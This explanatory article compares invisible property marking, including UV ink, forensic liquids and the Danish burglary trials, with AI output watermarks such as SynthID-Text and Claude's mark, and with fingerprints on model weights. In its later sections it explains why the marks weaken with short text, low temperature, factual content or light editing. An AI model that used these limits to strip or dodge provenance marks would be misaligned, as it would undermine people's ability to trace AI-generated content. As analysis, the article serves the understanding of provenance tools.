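# Invisible security marks on stolen goods as a precedent for invisible marks on AI outputs and model weights

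## How invisible property marking works

Property marking means putting an identifying mark on a possession so that police can trace its owner if it turns up after a theft. *Property Marking* (Laycock, 1985), a study for the British Home Office, traces the practice to personal symbols on Palaeolithic bone tools from about 25,000 years ago. Invisible marking is a recent form, in which householders write on a television or a bicycle in ink that shows only under an ultraviolet (UV) lamp. AI companies have since begun to hide statistical patterns in the text, images and sound their systems produce in a similar way, and researchers hide comparable marks inside the systems themselves. In each setting, somebody places the mark in advance, and it becomes useful only when somebody else comes across the item and wants to know where it came from.

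A forensic marking liquid is fluorescent but nearly invisible, and it carries a unique code that a database, called a register, links to an owner. Newmarket Primary School in Auckland had used one to mark a computer that burglars stole in August 2012. The next month, police seized about 450 items in one operation, including the computer. Officers found the liquid with a UV light, government scientists analysed it, and a sergeant returned the computer to the school, as New Zealand Police reported in February 2013.

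An owner marks an item and enters the code in a register. If the item is stolen and police recover it, they scan it under a lamp, read the code and look it up. They then either return the item or use the match to prosecute. The mark helps only after police recover the item. The liquid did not prevent the theft of the school's computer, and it would not have helped afterwards if the burglar had found a buyer who never came into contact with the police.

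The owner gets the item back only if every step works, so the chance of return is lower than the chance of any single step working. If registration, recovery, scanning, reading and keeping the register up to date each succeeded four times out of five, independently of one another, the owner would get the item back about one time in three. The success rate for recovery is probably much lower than four in five, since Laycock points out that police recover only a very small proportion of stolen goods.

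Scanning for marks depends on police habit, and marking could not catch on in Britain until forces accepted that they would routinely examine recovered goods for signs of ownership. The College of Policing, which sets professional guidance for police in England and Wales, now advises investigators to check recovered items routinely against property registers. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, officers in the West Midlands look for marks when they search the homes of burglary suspects, and they walk suspects under UV lamps in custody.

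### Fluorescent ink and the UV pen

The hidden writing works by fluorescence. A fluorescent molecule absorbs ultraviolet light, which people cannot see, loses a little of the energy, and almost at once emits the rest as visible light of a longer wavelength. The ink is otherwise transparent, so it is invisible in ordinary light. In *Oxadiazole-Based Fluorescent Dyes*, chemists wrote by hand on security paper with an ink they had prepared three months before. The writing was invisible in daylight and glowed a bright bluish-green under a 365-nanometre ultraviolet lamp. They used "UV-dull" paper, which gives off little glow of its own. Many everyday materials glow more, so an officer who sees something shine under the lamp has a reason to look closer but does not yet know who owns the item.

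What the owner writes is usually a postcode and house number. A British postcode may cover some twenty houses, so the number is needed to single one out. The Crime Prevention Website's *Methods of property marking and tagging* gives a worked example: number 50 in a street with the postcode XY5 2RS becomes XY52RS50, and a house in the same street with a name and no number, Gable End, becomes XY52RSGA. The result is a UV mark that an officer can read on the spot and follow to a front door without consulting any special register. American schemes asked more of people. Householders there had to register a personal code with the police or lodge a list of what they had marked, and Laycock thought the public postcode a considerable advantage for that reason. (It was not quite effortless. Of the South Wales householders who agreed to join the scheme that Laycock studied, 30% did not know their own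 postcode.)

The simple version sometimes works. Police investigating a series of burglaries in Romford, east of London, found electrical equipment in a suspect's house and identified it from the owners' UV marks, the Romford Recorder reported. But a postcode identifies a building, so the mark goes out of date when the owner moves. The Crime Prevention Website's *Why we must mark our property* observes that people who move often fail to re-mark their belongings. The usual advice is to put an X after the old code and write the new one beside it, which gets untidy once goods have changed hands a few times.

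Invisible marks are used partly because visible ones can spoil an item. Dover District Council's *Property marking* warns that a painted mark may lower resale value, and few people want a postcode engraved across a watch. A thief also has a harder time knowing which surface to clean if the mark is invisible, though less so with an ultraviolet lamp. However, a police officer can read an etched number immediately but needs the right equipment to read invisible ink. The ink also fades, so Dover District Council suggests marking places that hands seldom touch, such as the back of a games console.

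### From pens to forensic liquids

From about 2000, British burglary-prevention schemes largely replaced pens with forensic marking liquids. The liquids were attractive partly because they work on jewellery, which burglars like to steal. Pens are poorly suited to it, and only 4% of the participants in South Wales had marked any jewellery. A drop of liquid fits on a ring and doesn't change how it looks.

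The liquid changes how the reading works. Inside Science describes the sequence for one brand, SmartWater: the owner puts a drop on a laptop, police shine a UV lamp on the recovered machine, and if it lights up they send it to a laboratory, which matches the sample to its owner. The glow comes from a dye that helps officers find the spot. The identifying code is something else in the liquid, and *Fighting crime with forensics*, a survey of the American market, describes several forms of it:

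- Microdots are discs of metal or plastic, about a millimetre across or less, each inscribed with a serial number. An officer can read them through a pen-sized microscope.
- Synthetic DNA is manufactured genetic material in which the maker varies the sequence from customer to customer. Reading it takes laboratory analysis.
- Rare-earth mixtures carry the code in their particular combination of elements, which a chemist has to measure.

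A code such as XY52RS50 identifies an address without a register, but a DNA sequence reveals nothing about the owner until someone looks it up in one. Each maker keeps its own register, so police must work out which company to ask. Entries also go out of date when people legally sell or give away marked goods. A Californian police captain interviewed for *Fighting crime with forensics* conceded that any such system is only as good as its database, and said his force reminds residents to notify the company when they sell something.

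### Mark, sticker and register

Property marking has three parts with different functions, though promoters often describe it as a single measure that both deters burglars and reunites people with their belongings. The hidden mark identifies the item, and the register links the mark to a person. Neither can deter a burglar who doesn't know about them, so a warning sticker is placed on the door, the window or the item itself.

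The Danish Ministry of Justice's *Burglary prevention* (2018), an evaluation of a scheme in the city of Aarhus, distinguishes the mark from the sticker that advertises it. Residents applied an invisible liquid to their belongings, partly to identify the rightful owners of stolen goods, and put stickers on front doors and mailboxes to show that they had done so. In South Wales, the organisers told residents that the sticker was the most important element, so Laycock counted a household as taking part only if it displayed one outside. Another 185 households said they had marked their property but refused the sticker, mostly for fear of attracting burglars, and were counted as non-participants. Trials have given mixed results on whether stickers reduce burglary. The two parts can work separately, since a sticker could deter burglars from a house where nothing is marked, and an unadvertised mark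 could still help return a stolen computer to its school.

The parts can overlap in practice. New Zealand Police credited the Auckland identification to the UV light and the laboratory, but the liquid's manufacturer, SelectaDNA, wrote in *Stolen equipment returned to NZ school* that officers established the owner because of an orange warning sticker on the computer. Both accounts may be right, since police can also tell from a sticker that names the product which register to try.

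### The same parts in AI

An AI watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated content that a matching detector can read. A detector is software that tests content, or a model, for a particular mark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the idea for Claude, the company's language model, which writes one word at a time. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and a random number normally determines which one Claude writes. With watermarking, the choice instead depends on the few preceding words and a key, a secret value that determines the pattern. Someone who has the key can later check whether the word choices in the text are the ones the key would have produced.

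A text watermark is better hidden than invisible ink. Anyone can buy a UV lamp to see the ink, but readers cannot detect a watermark without the key, however closely they read, and AI companies guard their keys and detectors closely. Stellman (2026) notes in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people cannot test for Claude's mark.

Signed metadata differs from a watermark, though people easily confuse the two. It is a note attached to a file that records how the file was made, with a cryptographic signature that lets a reader check who issued the note and whether anyone has altered it since. The main standard is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. Claude attaches such a note to the picture files it produces. The note is not hidden, and any C2PA-aware program can read it. Among marks on household goods, it most resembles a tamper-evident label on the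 underside of a computer, and like a label, it can become detached from the file.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. A developer can add a planted fingerprint, which is a secret behaviour or pattern used to recognise copies later. An examiner may also be able to use an intrinsic fingerprint, a feature left over from ordinary training that copies and descendants share. An intrinsic fingerprint is like the scratch or crest on a household item that Dover District Council tells owners to photograph in case the item goes missing.

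Any of these readings can result in a missed mark or a false one. An officer with a lamp, for example, may overlook a worn mark or mistake a fluorescent stain for one. Two rates measure how often these errors happen. The true positive rate is the share of marked items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it flags.

A small example shows the trade-off between missing marked text and wrongly flagging unmarked text. Every's *Claude's Text Watermark, Explained* (2026) gives a toy paragraph with eight places where another word would have worked. Seven of the eight choices match the key in the watermarked version, and four match by chance in an ordinary version. If each place has a seven in eight chance of matching in marked text and an even chance in unmarked text, a detector that requires seven matches catches about 74% of marked paragraphs and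 wrongly flags about 3.5% of unmarked ones. Lowering the threshold to six raises those figures to 93% and 14%. Longer text reduces both errors. With eighty such places and a threshold of sixty, the detector catches more than 99.9% of marked passages and wrongly flags about four unmarked ones in a million. Anthropic has not published its real settings, so these figures can't be used to estimate the accuracy of Claude's detector.

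Detecting a mark with few errors does not by itself identify who is behind the item. Under the lamp, the glow of a forensic marking liquid shows only that the liquid is present, and its code identifies the owner. Claude's watermark shows presence but has no such code. Anthropic states that the mark contains no information about the user, the user's organisation or the conversation, and that a positive result means only that Claude was probably involved at some point, perhaps as an editor of somebody else's writing. The mark still points to the tool, because only Anthropic should be using that key. A watermark could in principle carry a user's identity as well, but telling a million users apart would take a code of at least twenty binary digits, all of which would have to fit in the same limited supply of interchangeable words.

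The roles in the three cases line up as follows.

| Role | Household goods | AI outputs | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The householder | Usually no victim of theft; the mark points to the AI company's tool | The developer |
| Marker | The householder, sometimes with police help | The AI company, automatically, as the system generates content | The developer, for a planted fingerprint; nobody, for an intrinsic one |
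| Wrongdoer | A burglar or a dealer in stolen goods | Often nobody; sometimes a person passing off AI content as something else | Whoever copies the weights without permission |
| Reader | Police with a UV lamp, then a microscope or laboratory for forensic liquids | Someone with access to the detector; anyone with suitable software, for signed metadata | The developer or an outside examiner, testing a suspect model |
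| Register | The public address system, or the liquid maker's database | None that lists users; the key links the mark to the company | The developer's own record of the fingerprint |

The theft of model weights closely resembles the theft of marked goods, because both involve an owner, a thief, and a suspect item that may turn up in someone else's hands. They differ in what happens after a match. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer has nothing to collect from a police store and can only use the match to support a legal claim or a prosecution. AI outputs resemble stolen goods less, because someone who pastes a paragraph from Claude into a report has normally stolen nothing, and no one wants the paragraph back.

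## What trials of property marking found

Researchers have studied property marking's effect on burglary more often, and with better methods, than its effect on the return of stolen goods. The strongest tests come from Denmark, where researchers randomly assigned houses to groups. Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to mark their belongings probably also lock their windows, so researchers who simply compared volunteers with everyone else would attribute the effect of the locks to the marking.

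### Two randomised trials in Denmark

The Aarhus trial began in autumn 2016 and covered 6,607 houses, all burgled in the previous few years. The municipality offered a free marking kit to about half of them and told the other half nothing. Kyvsgaard (2018), in *Forebyggelse af indbrud*, compared police records for the two groups over the next fifteen and a half months. Of the households offered a kit, 56% asked for one, but only 32% had a sticker at the entrance when an observer checked in July 2017. Burglars struck 4.7% of the houses offered a kit and 6.2% of the others. If the offer had made no difference, a gap that large would have arisen by chance about one time in forty.

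The pattern within the trial group is harder to explain.

| Group | Houses | Burglary rate |
|---|---|---|
| Joined and displayed stickers | 1,080 | 3.8% |
| Joined, no visible sticker | 808 | 4.6% |
| Had the offer but never joined | 1,490 | 5.5% |
| Control group | 3,225 | 6.2% |

Households that never joined had neither liquid nor stickers, yet they suffered fewer burglaries than the control group. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the total is awkward too. In Justitsministeriets Forskningskontor's *Forebyggelse af indbrud*, a later report with the same title, researchers put the trial group's overall reduction at 21%, after allowing for slightly shorter observation of some houses. If stickers were the only cause, and 32% of houses had them, the stickers must have cut the risk at those houses by about two-thirds. The rate at those houses was in fact only about 39% below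 the control group's, and some of that probably reflects the kind of resident who follows instructions. (Some people may have displayed a sticker at other times of the year, so the 32% is approximate.)

The timing of the burglaries is also evidence against the stickers. Nearly two-thirds of the burglaries up to the end of February 2017 were at control houses, but after that the two groups had equal shares. At the start of February, observers had checked 120 trial houses and found no sticker on 59, so at the end of the month the organisers e-mailed participants to urge them to put the stickers up. The gap between the groups therefore closed at about the time of this e-mail.

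Kyvsgaard suspected that the offer itself had made people more careful for a while. Someone who has just had a letter about burglary may leave a light on during a holiday or ask a neighbour to watch the house. Researchers call this a Hawthorne effect, where people change their behaviour because they are part of a study. Kyvsgaard thought it less likely that burglars had avoided homes with stickers at first and then realised within a few months that the marking did not make them easier to catch.

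A second trial, in the North Zealand police district, covered 12,000 recently burgled houses in three groups. One group was offered a free kit, another got a letter of advice on preventing burglary, and the rest were not contacted. Again 56% of the households offered a kit joined, and 29% displayed stickers. The Danish Ministry of Justice reported that, over slightly more than fifteen months, the trial group's risk of burglary was not markedly lower than the control group's. The researchers found a short-lived effect but considered it fairly uncertain, and a follow-up in Aarhus confirmed that the effect there had also been short-lived. The advice letter had no detectable effect. This is some evidence against the awareness explanation for the Aarhus result, although a free kit with reminders may hold people's attention longer than a letter does.

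The North Zealand trial does not rule out a modest effect from stickers. Houses that displayed them had a somewhat lower burglary rate than control houses, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance and the owners were again self-selected. Low take-up also makes an effect harder to detect. If stickers cut a house's risk by a quarter and 29% of houses display them, the risk for the whole group falls by only about 7%, too little for a trial of this size to detect reliably. Reviewers for *Micro Places*, part of the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's catalogue of policing studies, graded the trial "very rigorous" and its outcome "no evidence of effect".

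### Publicity and police visits

The organisers in Aarhus kept their trial out of the news so that they could measure the effect of the stickers and little else. The organisers of two British trials, which found much larger reductions, publicised theirs and sent police officers from door to door.

In the three South Wales villages that Laycock studied, burglaries fell from 128 in the year before the launch to 74 in the year after. Burglaries of participants' homes fell from 91 to 35, while those of non-participants' homes went from 37 to 39. Burglars do not seem to have moved on to non-participants' homes, perhaps because 72% of households had joined and few easy targets remained.

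Marking was only a small part of what residents and burglars noticed that winter. The chief constable wrote to every household, local television covered the launch, and ten teams of officers spent four days calling at houses in a fairly isolated valley. Laycock thought the officers had almost certainly called at the burglars' homes too.

The pattern of losses also does not look much like an effect of the marks themselves. Among participants, thefts of goods that people could have marked fell from 31 to 11, while thefts of unmarked cash from prepayment fuel meters fell from 32 to 10. Some of the meter thefts may never have happened. Laycock cites an estimate that as many as 80% of such reports came from householders who had emptied their own meters, which would have been harder to pass off as burglary after joining a police scheme. In the two villages with less crime, however, thefts of markable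 goods from participants fell from ten to none and other burglaries hardly changed. This fits the idea that a burglar who wants a television avoids a house with a sticker, though the numbers are very small. Laycock thought the project had tested the stickers advertising the marking as much as the marking itself.

In May and June 2018, police in West Bromwich handed out 345 kits of forensic marking liquid, enough for 31% of the homes in one neighbourhood. They also put stickers on doors or windows and signs on lamp posts. *A quasi-experimental evaluation of the impact of forensic property marking* (Chainey, 2021) compared the neighbourhood with three similar areas. The neighbourhood had 49 burglaries in the year before the scheme and 5 in the first six months after police began to promote it, so the later count was about 0.10 of the earlier one. In the comparison areas, the ratio was about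 0.57, close to what one would expect when comparing six months with twelve. Chainey divided the first ratio by the second to get 0.18, an 82% reduction relative to the comparison areas.

In the next six months burglary rose by 84% relative to the comparison areas, measured against the same months a year earlier, and within a year it had returned to its old level. The signs and stickers were still up when Chainey visited in 2019, so their presence alone can't have been enough to keep burglary down. One possible reason is that burglars lower their estimate of the risk when they offend without being caught, or hear of others who have. Another is that uniformed officers on the doorstep had frightened burglars off for a time, and would have done so without any kits. Some burglary also moved to the surrounding streets, where it rose from 25 to 31 as burglaries in the neighbourhood fell from 25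 in one six-month period to 5 in the next.

Vehicle crime in the neighbourhood fell by 48% relative to the comparison areas, although the scheme was for household goods. Chainey suggested thieves might have assumed that cars and their contents were marked too. In Aarhus, where there were stickers but no street signs or police visits, thefts of and from cars were about equally common in the two groups. This suggests that the visits and signs caused the fall in West Bromwich, though the two places differ in many other ways.

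A sign can affect thieves even when the goods are unmarked. For *‘Cycle Thieves, We Are Watching You’*, Nettle, Nott and Bateson (2012) put up signs with a picture of watching eyes above bicycle racks at three places on a university campus. Thefts there fell by 62% over the following year, but thefts on the rest of the campus rose by 65%, so some thieves probably went to other racks. None of the burglary trials compared stickers alone with stickers plus marking, so they cannot show whether the liquid adds to the deterrent effect.

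Stickers have also failed to reduce burglary even briefly. *Operation Identification* (Knutsson, 1984) tracked burglary in an area of about 3,500 houses outside Stockholm for four years before a marking scheme began and four years after. Observers checked every house for stickers three times, and the share displaying them rose from about 13% to nearly 30%. Houses with stickers were no safer than houses with no protection. Houses with alarms did have a lower risk, so the study could detect an effect where one existed. Knutsson also interviewed a small number of burglars, most of whom had seen the warning sign. Nearly half did not know what it meant.

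The American results are more mixed. Heller, Stenzel and colleagues (1975) telephoned 99 marking projects and visited 18 of them for a national evaluation. In Laycock's summary, participants had fewer burglaries after joining than before, by 33% in Seattle and 25% in St. Louis, but burglary did not fall city-wide in cities with projects. Burglars may have gone to other houses, or too few people may have joined to affect the total. People may also have joined after an unusually bad year, and the next year would probably have been better anyway. The Danish researchers raise this last possibility about a more recent Swedish trial, where burglary had risen sharply in the trial areas just before the scheme started.

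### Claims by makers and police forces

In July 1985 Lord Glenarthur, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that the South Wales project had been successful and had cut domestic burglary by 40% (Hansard, 1985). The figure was right, but Laycock had warned that the valley was carefully chosen and that other places might not get the same result.

The maker SelectaDNA overstated the Aarhus result. Its *Danish Govt Confirms Burglary Reduction Stats* says the Danish report "officially confirms" that the company's marking cuts the risk of burglary by at least 25% when residents display proper signs. Kyvsgaard's figure of about 25% was for the whole trial group, and two-thirds of that group displayed no sticker. "At least" is also wrong, because with 160 burglaries in one group and 199 in the other, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of roughly 6% to 38% for the reduction.

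London's Metropolitan Police claimed an 85% reduction from a pilot in the borough of Brent, where it distributed 1,000 packs of SmartWater and put up 40 street signs. It projected savings of £500,000 and about 15,000 police hours, and extended the scheme, under the name MetTrace, to 440,000 homes. Hodgson, Wade and colleagues point out in *Public Confidence and Crime Reduction* (2018) that the force assessed its own scheme and also increased policing where it used the liquid. The pilot therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction was due to the extra policing.

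*Cooling hot property?*, Raphael's doctoral thesis, reported a smaller effect from a larger comparison in London. It compared about 5,000 households in trial areas, where police visited homes and marked residents' belongings, with as many in control areas. Burglary fell in both, but the fall was 21% larger in the trial areas. The Danish researchers who summarise the thesis consider the effect uncertain because the study did not assign areas at random.

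Hodgson and colleagues evaluated property marking schemes in and around Telford for West Mercia Police. Police gave out SmartWater in three areas and ordinary UV pens in a fourth, with similar warning signs in each. The researchers estimated that the schemes coincided with a fall in burglary of between 10% and 50%, but they too could not say that the schemes had caused it, because police had picked the areas themselves and burglary was too rare for a confident comparison of trends.

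Studies that asked offenders whether property marking deters them got very different answers. In a survey of 101 offenders in Doncaster, 74% said that a SmartWater label would deter them from targeting a house, and they ranked the product above CCTV and police patrols as a deterrent. A consultancy carried out that survey for SmartWater, which sells the product, and Hodgson and colleagues found little information about its methods. In research for the Home Office, only 25% of offenders said that property marking would deter them. Differences in how the questions were worded or which offenders were chosen could explain part of the gap, and what burglars tell an interviewer may not match what they do.

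The table sets each burglary figure beside the comparison that produced it and the organisations that supported the work.

| Place | Basis of comparison | Change in burglary | Funding and support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus | Random assignment of houses | 21% lower, all of it early on | TrygFonden, a Danish foundation |
| North Zealand | Random assignment of houses | No marked difference | TrygFonden |
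| West Bromwich | Three matched areas | 82% lower for six months, then back to the old level | Police distributed the kits; Chainey declared no conflict of interest |
| Telford | Treated and untreated areas | About 10–50% lower, cause unknown | The local police and crime commissioner for the scheme; a public research council for the evaluation |
| Stockholm | Houses with and without stickers | No difference | Sweden's National Council for Crime Prevention, in part |
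| South Wales | Before and after, with non-participants alongside | About 40% lower | Home Office study; the Post Office and a pen maker gave equipment |
| Brent | The police force's own assessment | 85% lower | Metropolitan Police project |

The largest reductions come from studies without random assignment, although one such study, in Stockholm, found no effect. Police forces that had spent public money on kits and signs also had a reason to want good results, so commercial interest does not fully explain the inflated claims. *The prevention of domestic burglary*, a paper from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN), gives property marking the label "moderate evidence", meaning that a limited number of studies have shown promise. That label seems generous for a lasting effect on burglary.

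### Whether stolen goods came back

There is less evidence on the return of stolen goods, but it is more consistent. The American evaluators found no evidence that marking appreciably increased recovery or return. They also found no increase in arrests or convictions, and the marks did not make it significantly harder for thieves to dispose of stolen goods. In Stockholm, Knutsson found that households with marked goods were not significantly more likely to get them back, and police cleared up no more of the burglaries at participating houses than at others.

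In South Wales the scheme did not lead to the return of any stolen goods, partly because few of them were marked. Participants reported only four stolen items as marked, two televisions and two hi-fi units, even though police had visited their homes twice and offered to help mark their goods. If each item had a one in ten chance of reaching the police, there was about a 66% chance that none would. The Welsh result is therefore weak evidence of whether the ink worked. It does show that few marked goods reach the point where the ink could be useful, even after an unusually energetic campaign.

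The Aarhus evaluation did not cover police use of the marks, but the one in North Zealand did. The ministry described their significance for police work as "extremely small" and suggested three reasons:

- Very few of the items that police seized carried a mark.
- Very few of the householders who had received kits had registered their codes in the database that police consult.
- Police solve only a small share of burglaries.

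The last of these is not peculiar to Denmark. Chainey cites a detection rate for burglary of 5% in England and Wales in 2018.

These weaknesses multiply. Suppose that owners have marked 30% of the items that burglars steal, and that police seize 10% of those marked items. Suppose also that officers scan 50% of what they seize, and that owners have registered 30% of the codes that officers then find. The figures are only illustrative, and the Danish experience suggests that the one for registration is generous. Of 1,000 stolen items, 300 carry a mark, police seize 30 of those and scan 15, and four or five lead to an owner:

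0.30 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.0045, or 0.45%.

That is about one stolen item in 220. Doubling any one of the four rates would double the result, but some rates have more room to rise than others. With the other rates unchanged, the share of items traced would rise to 0.9% if police scanned everything they seized, to 1.5% if owners either marked every item or registered every code, and to 4.5% if police seized every marked item.

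In this example, police seize only 10% of stolen goods, so they could trace no more than that even if owners marked and registered everything they had and police scanned every item they seized. Marking campaigns can improve marking, registration and scanning, and perfecting all three would raise the share traced about 22-fold. But it was difficult to get people to mark their belongings in South Wales, and to get them to register in North Zealand.

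Tracing an owner does not always help, either. Laycock mentions anecdotal evidence that people would rather not have an old television back once the insurer has paid for a new one. They do want old jewellery and other things of sentimental value back, but these are hard to mark with a pen.

### What the hidden mark prevents

A hidden mark prevents almost nothing. Neither a burglar nor a buyer of stolen goods can see the ink, and Hodgson and colleagues cite a study in Nottingham and Mansfield in which offenders gave this as a reason for not worrying about marking. The sticker may deter some burglars for a few months, but the two randomised trials leave even that uncertain.

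The ink could still help indirectly by making the sticker's warning true. According to Knutsson, some burglars would have to ignore the sticker, steal marked goods and suffer for it, and other burglars would have to hear about it. If police trace fewer than one stolen item in 200, few burglars will suffer for stealing marked goods, and many more will find that nothing happens to them.

Chainey recommends that police check second-hand dealers for marked goods and publicise any prosecution that follows. West Bromwich would have had few prosecutions to publicise. Between 2017 and 2019, police charged so few people with burglary in the study area that Chainey had to drop a plan to test whether marking led to more charges.

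## How AI-generated text, images and sound are marked

Property-marking schemes depended on householders to mark their belongings, and few stolen goods carried a mark. An AI company's software can mark everything a system produces without any action by the user. Finding somewhere to put the mark is harder. A television can be marked on its back panel, but a paragraph consists only of words, and changing them could change its meaning.

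### Choosing words with a key

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the text so far. In Anthropic's example about the weather, it might give "grey" and "overcast" 40% each and divide the rest among "wet", "windy" and thousands of less likely tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

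To make Claude's choice depend on the key instead, the software puts the key and the last few tokens through a hash function. This produces a number, called the seed, which looks random but is always the same for the same input. The seed then guides the choice of the next token. Anthropic compares the method to playing Monopoly with successive digits of pi rather than a die. The players would notice no difference, but someone who had a record of the moves and knew the digits of pi could later work out that the game had used them.

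To test a passage, a detector that has the key goes through it token by token. It recomputes each seed from the preceding tokens and checks whether the next token is one the seed favoured. The detector doesn't need the user's request or even the language model. In a passage that a person wrote unaided, the favoured tokens should appear about as often as they would by chance.

This family of watermarks goes back to a proposal by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who was then on leave at OpenAI. He first described it publicly in a November 2022 lecture, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. OpenAI would use a key that only it knew to choose tokens in a way that secretly raised a score computed from short runs of tokens. Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, had built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. Aaronson writes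 in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it worried that customers would dislike the idea and move to a competitor. He describes the scheme Google later adopted as "extremely similar" to his.

In the 2022 lecture, Aaronson also considered an alternative closer to a property register, in which OpenAI would keep a copy of everything its model wrote and search the collection when somebody asked about a text. He thought this might be necessary in serious criminal cases, but saw a privacy problem, since answering questions about one text could reveal how other people had been using the model. A watermark does not require storing conversations. A match in the stored collection would also mean little for text that many writers would produce identically, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

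### SynthID-Text's tournament

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). In the paper's experiments, the seed came from the key and the last four tokens. It gave every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by the toss of a coin. The software then drew several candidates for the next token using the model's ordinary probabilities and ran a knockout tournament between them. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score won, with ties settled at random, and the winners went on to another round with new scores. A three-round tournament starts with eight candidates, some of which may be the same token.

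A single round with two candidates is enough to leave a detectable trace. There are two cases:

- The two draws produce different words. Their scores are equally likely to be 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. The winner has a score of 1 in three of these four cases, so its mean score is 0.75.
- Both draws produce the same word. There is then only one score, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mean is 0.5.

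If the two draws produce the same word half the time, the mean score of the chosen words is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. Text written without the key has a mean score of 0.5.

This raises the score without making any particular word more likely on average. Suppose that "grey" and "overcast" are the only candidates and are equally likely. When "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins unless both draws are "overcast", so it has a 75% chance. When the scores are reversed it has a 25% chance, and when they are equal it has a 50% chance. Averaged over all four combinations, the chance is 50%, the same as without a watermark. The key affects only where "grey" appears, and a reader without the key cannot tell those places from any others.

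Some other schemes use the key to select a list of favoured tokens from the vocabulary at each step, then raise the probability of every token on it. SynthID-Text can also run in a mode that distorts the probabilities, with more than two candidates in each match. This mode makes the mark easier to detect but lowers the quality of the text somewhat. Google uses the non-distorting mode in its Gemini chatbot.

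### How length affects detection

An average score of 0.625 in a short passage could easily be luck. A single score in unmarked text is like a coin toss, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the average of *n* such scores has a standard deviation of 0.5/√*n*. The expected excess from the watermark is 0.125 whatever the length. Measured in standard deviations, it is therefore

0.125 ÷ (0.5/√*n*) = 0.25√*n*.

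The table applies this to three text lengths, treating each word as one token and assuming the scores are independent. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption about unmarked text. The last column gives the detector's true positive rate when its false positive rate is about 1%.

| Words | Expected total score, unmarked | Expected total score, marked | Excess in standard deviations | Marked passages caught |
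|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 31 | 1.8 | About a quarter |
| 200 | 100 | 125 | 3.5 | About 89% |
| 800 | 400 | 500 | 7.1 | More than 99.99% |

A passage must be four times as long to double the excess. At 50 words, about 6% of unmarked passages would score 31 or more by luck. At 800 words, fewer than one unmarked passage in a trillion would score 500 or more. The European code of practice that Anthropic has signed does not require watermarks in text shorter than 200 tokens, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*.

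Real systems get more evidence from each word by playing more rounds. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30, which would need more than a billion starting candidates for every token if the software actually ran the tournament. It can instead calculate each token's chance of winning. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the rule for one round:

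new probability = old probability × (1 + score − *r*),

where *r* is the combined probability of all the tokens that score 1 in that round. When "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, *r* is 0.5, and the probability of "grey" rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, the same figure as before.

The second round starts from these new probabilities of 75% and 25%. Two draws are now more likely to produce the same word, so the expected excess falls from 0.125 to about 0.094. If the first round was a tie, the odds are still even and the expected excess stays at 0.125. On average, a second round raises the expected excess in a 200-word passage from 3.5 standard deviations to 4.7. Later rounds add less and less, because each round reduces the remaining uncertainty about the next word. To allow for this, the detector in *TextSeal* (2026) gives more weight to the scores from early rounds.

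Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by sending a random share of Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, which is within the range of chance. Few users would rate a response because of a slightly odd word, so the ratings alone could miss a subtle loss of quality. However, human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference. Dathathri and colleagues do report one drawback, which is that a watermarked model's answers to the same question vary somewhat less. This is expected because the same key and the same preceding words produce the same scores.

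The watermark can also make a model loop repetitively, because the same short run of tokens produces the same seed each time it recurs. To prevent this, the software checks whether it has already used a run of four tokens. If it has, it chooses the next token with ordinary randomness, which leaves that token unmarked.

### Facts, code and proofreading

The tournament has an effect only when the two candidates differ. The expected excess in one round is a quarter of the chance that they differ, or 0.125 when they differ half the time. If one word has a probability of 90% and another 10%, the candidates differ only 18% of the time and the excess falls to 0.045. It would then take about 1,500 words to gather as much evidence as 200 words give at an excess of 0.125. If the probabilities were 99% and 1%, it would take about 128,000 words.

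Factual writing often leaves only one right choice for the next word. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is right. Code is similar, since changing one symbol may stop a program from working, though comments and some names leave room for choice. Facts and code pose roughly the same problem for a text watermark as jewellery does for a UV pen, because they are often the valuable part but have little room for a mark.

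The problem may grow as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer candidates for the next token, which leaves fewer real choices for embedding the mark. A developer can also reduce the choice by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely. At a temperature of zero, the model always produces the most likely token, so the key has no influence.

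Light proofreading also leaves little trace, because Claude chooses few of the words. If Claude changed 20 words in a 1,000-word essay and copied the rest, the new words would add about 2.5 to a total score that would otherwise be around 500, at the rate in the one-round example. The total for an unmarked essay of that length typically varies by about 16 in either direction, so nobody could detect the addition. If Claude rewrote 400 of the words, the excess would be about 50, or roughly three standard deviations. A translation carries the full mark even though the ideas are someone else's, because Claude chooses every word of it.

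The watermark therefore measures how many free choices the model made, which corresponds only loosely to how much help the user had. A student who has Claude solve a mathematics problem in three lines of equations may submit work with a weaker watermark than one who writes an essay alone and has Claude polish the style.

### Images, video and sound

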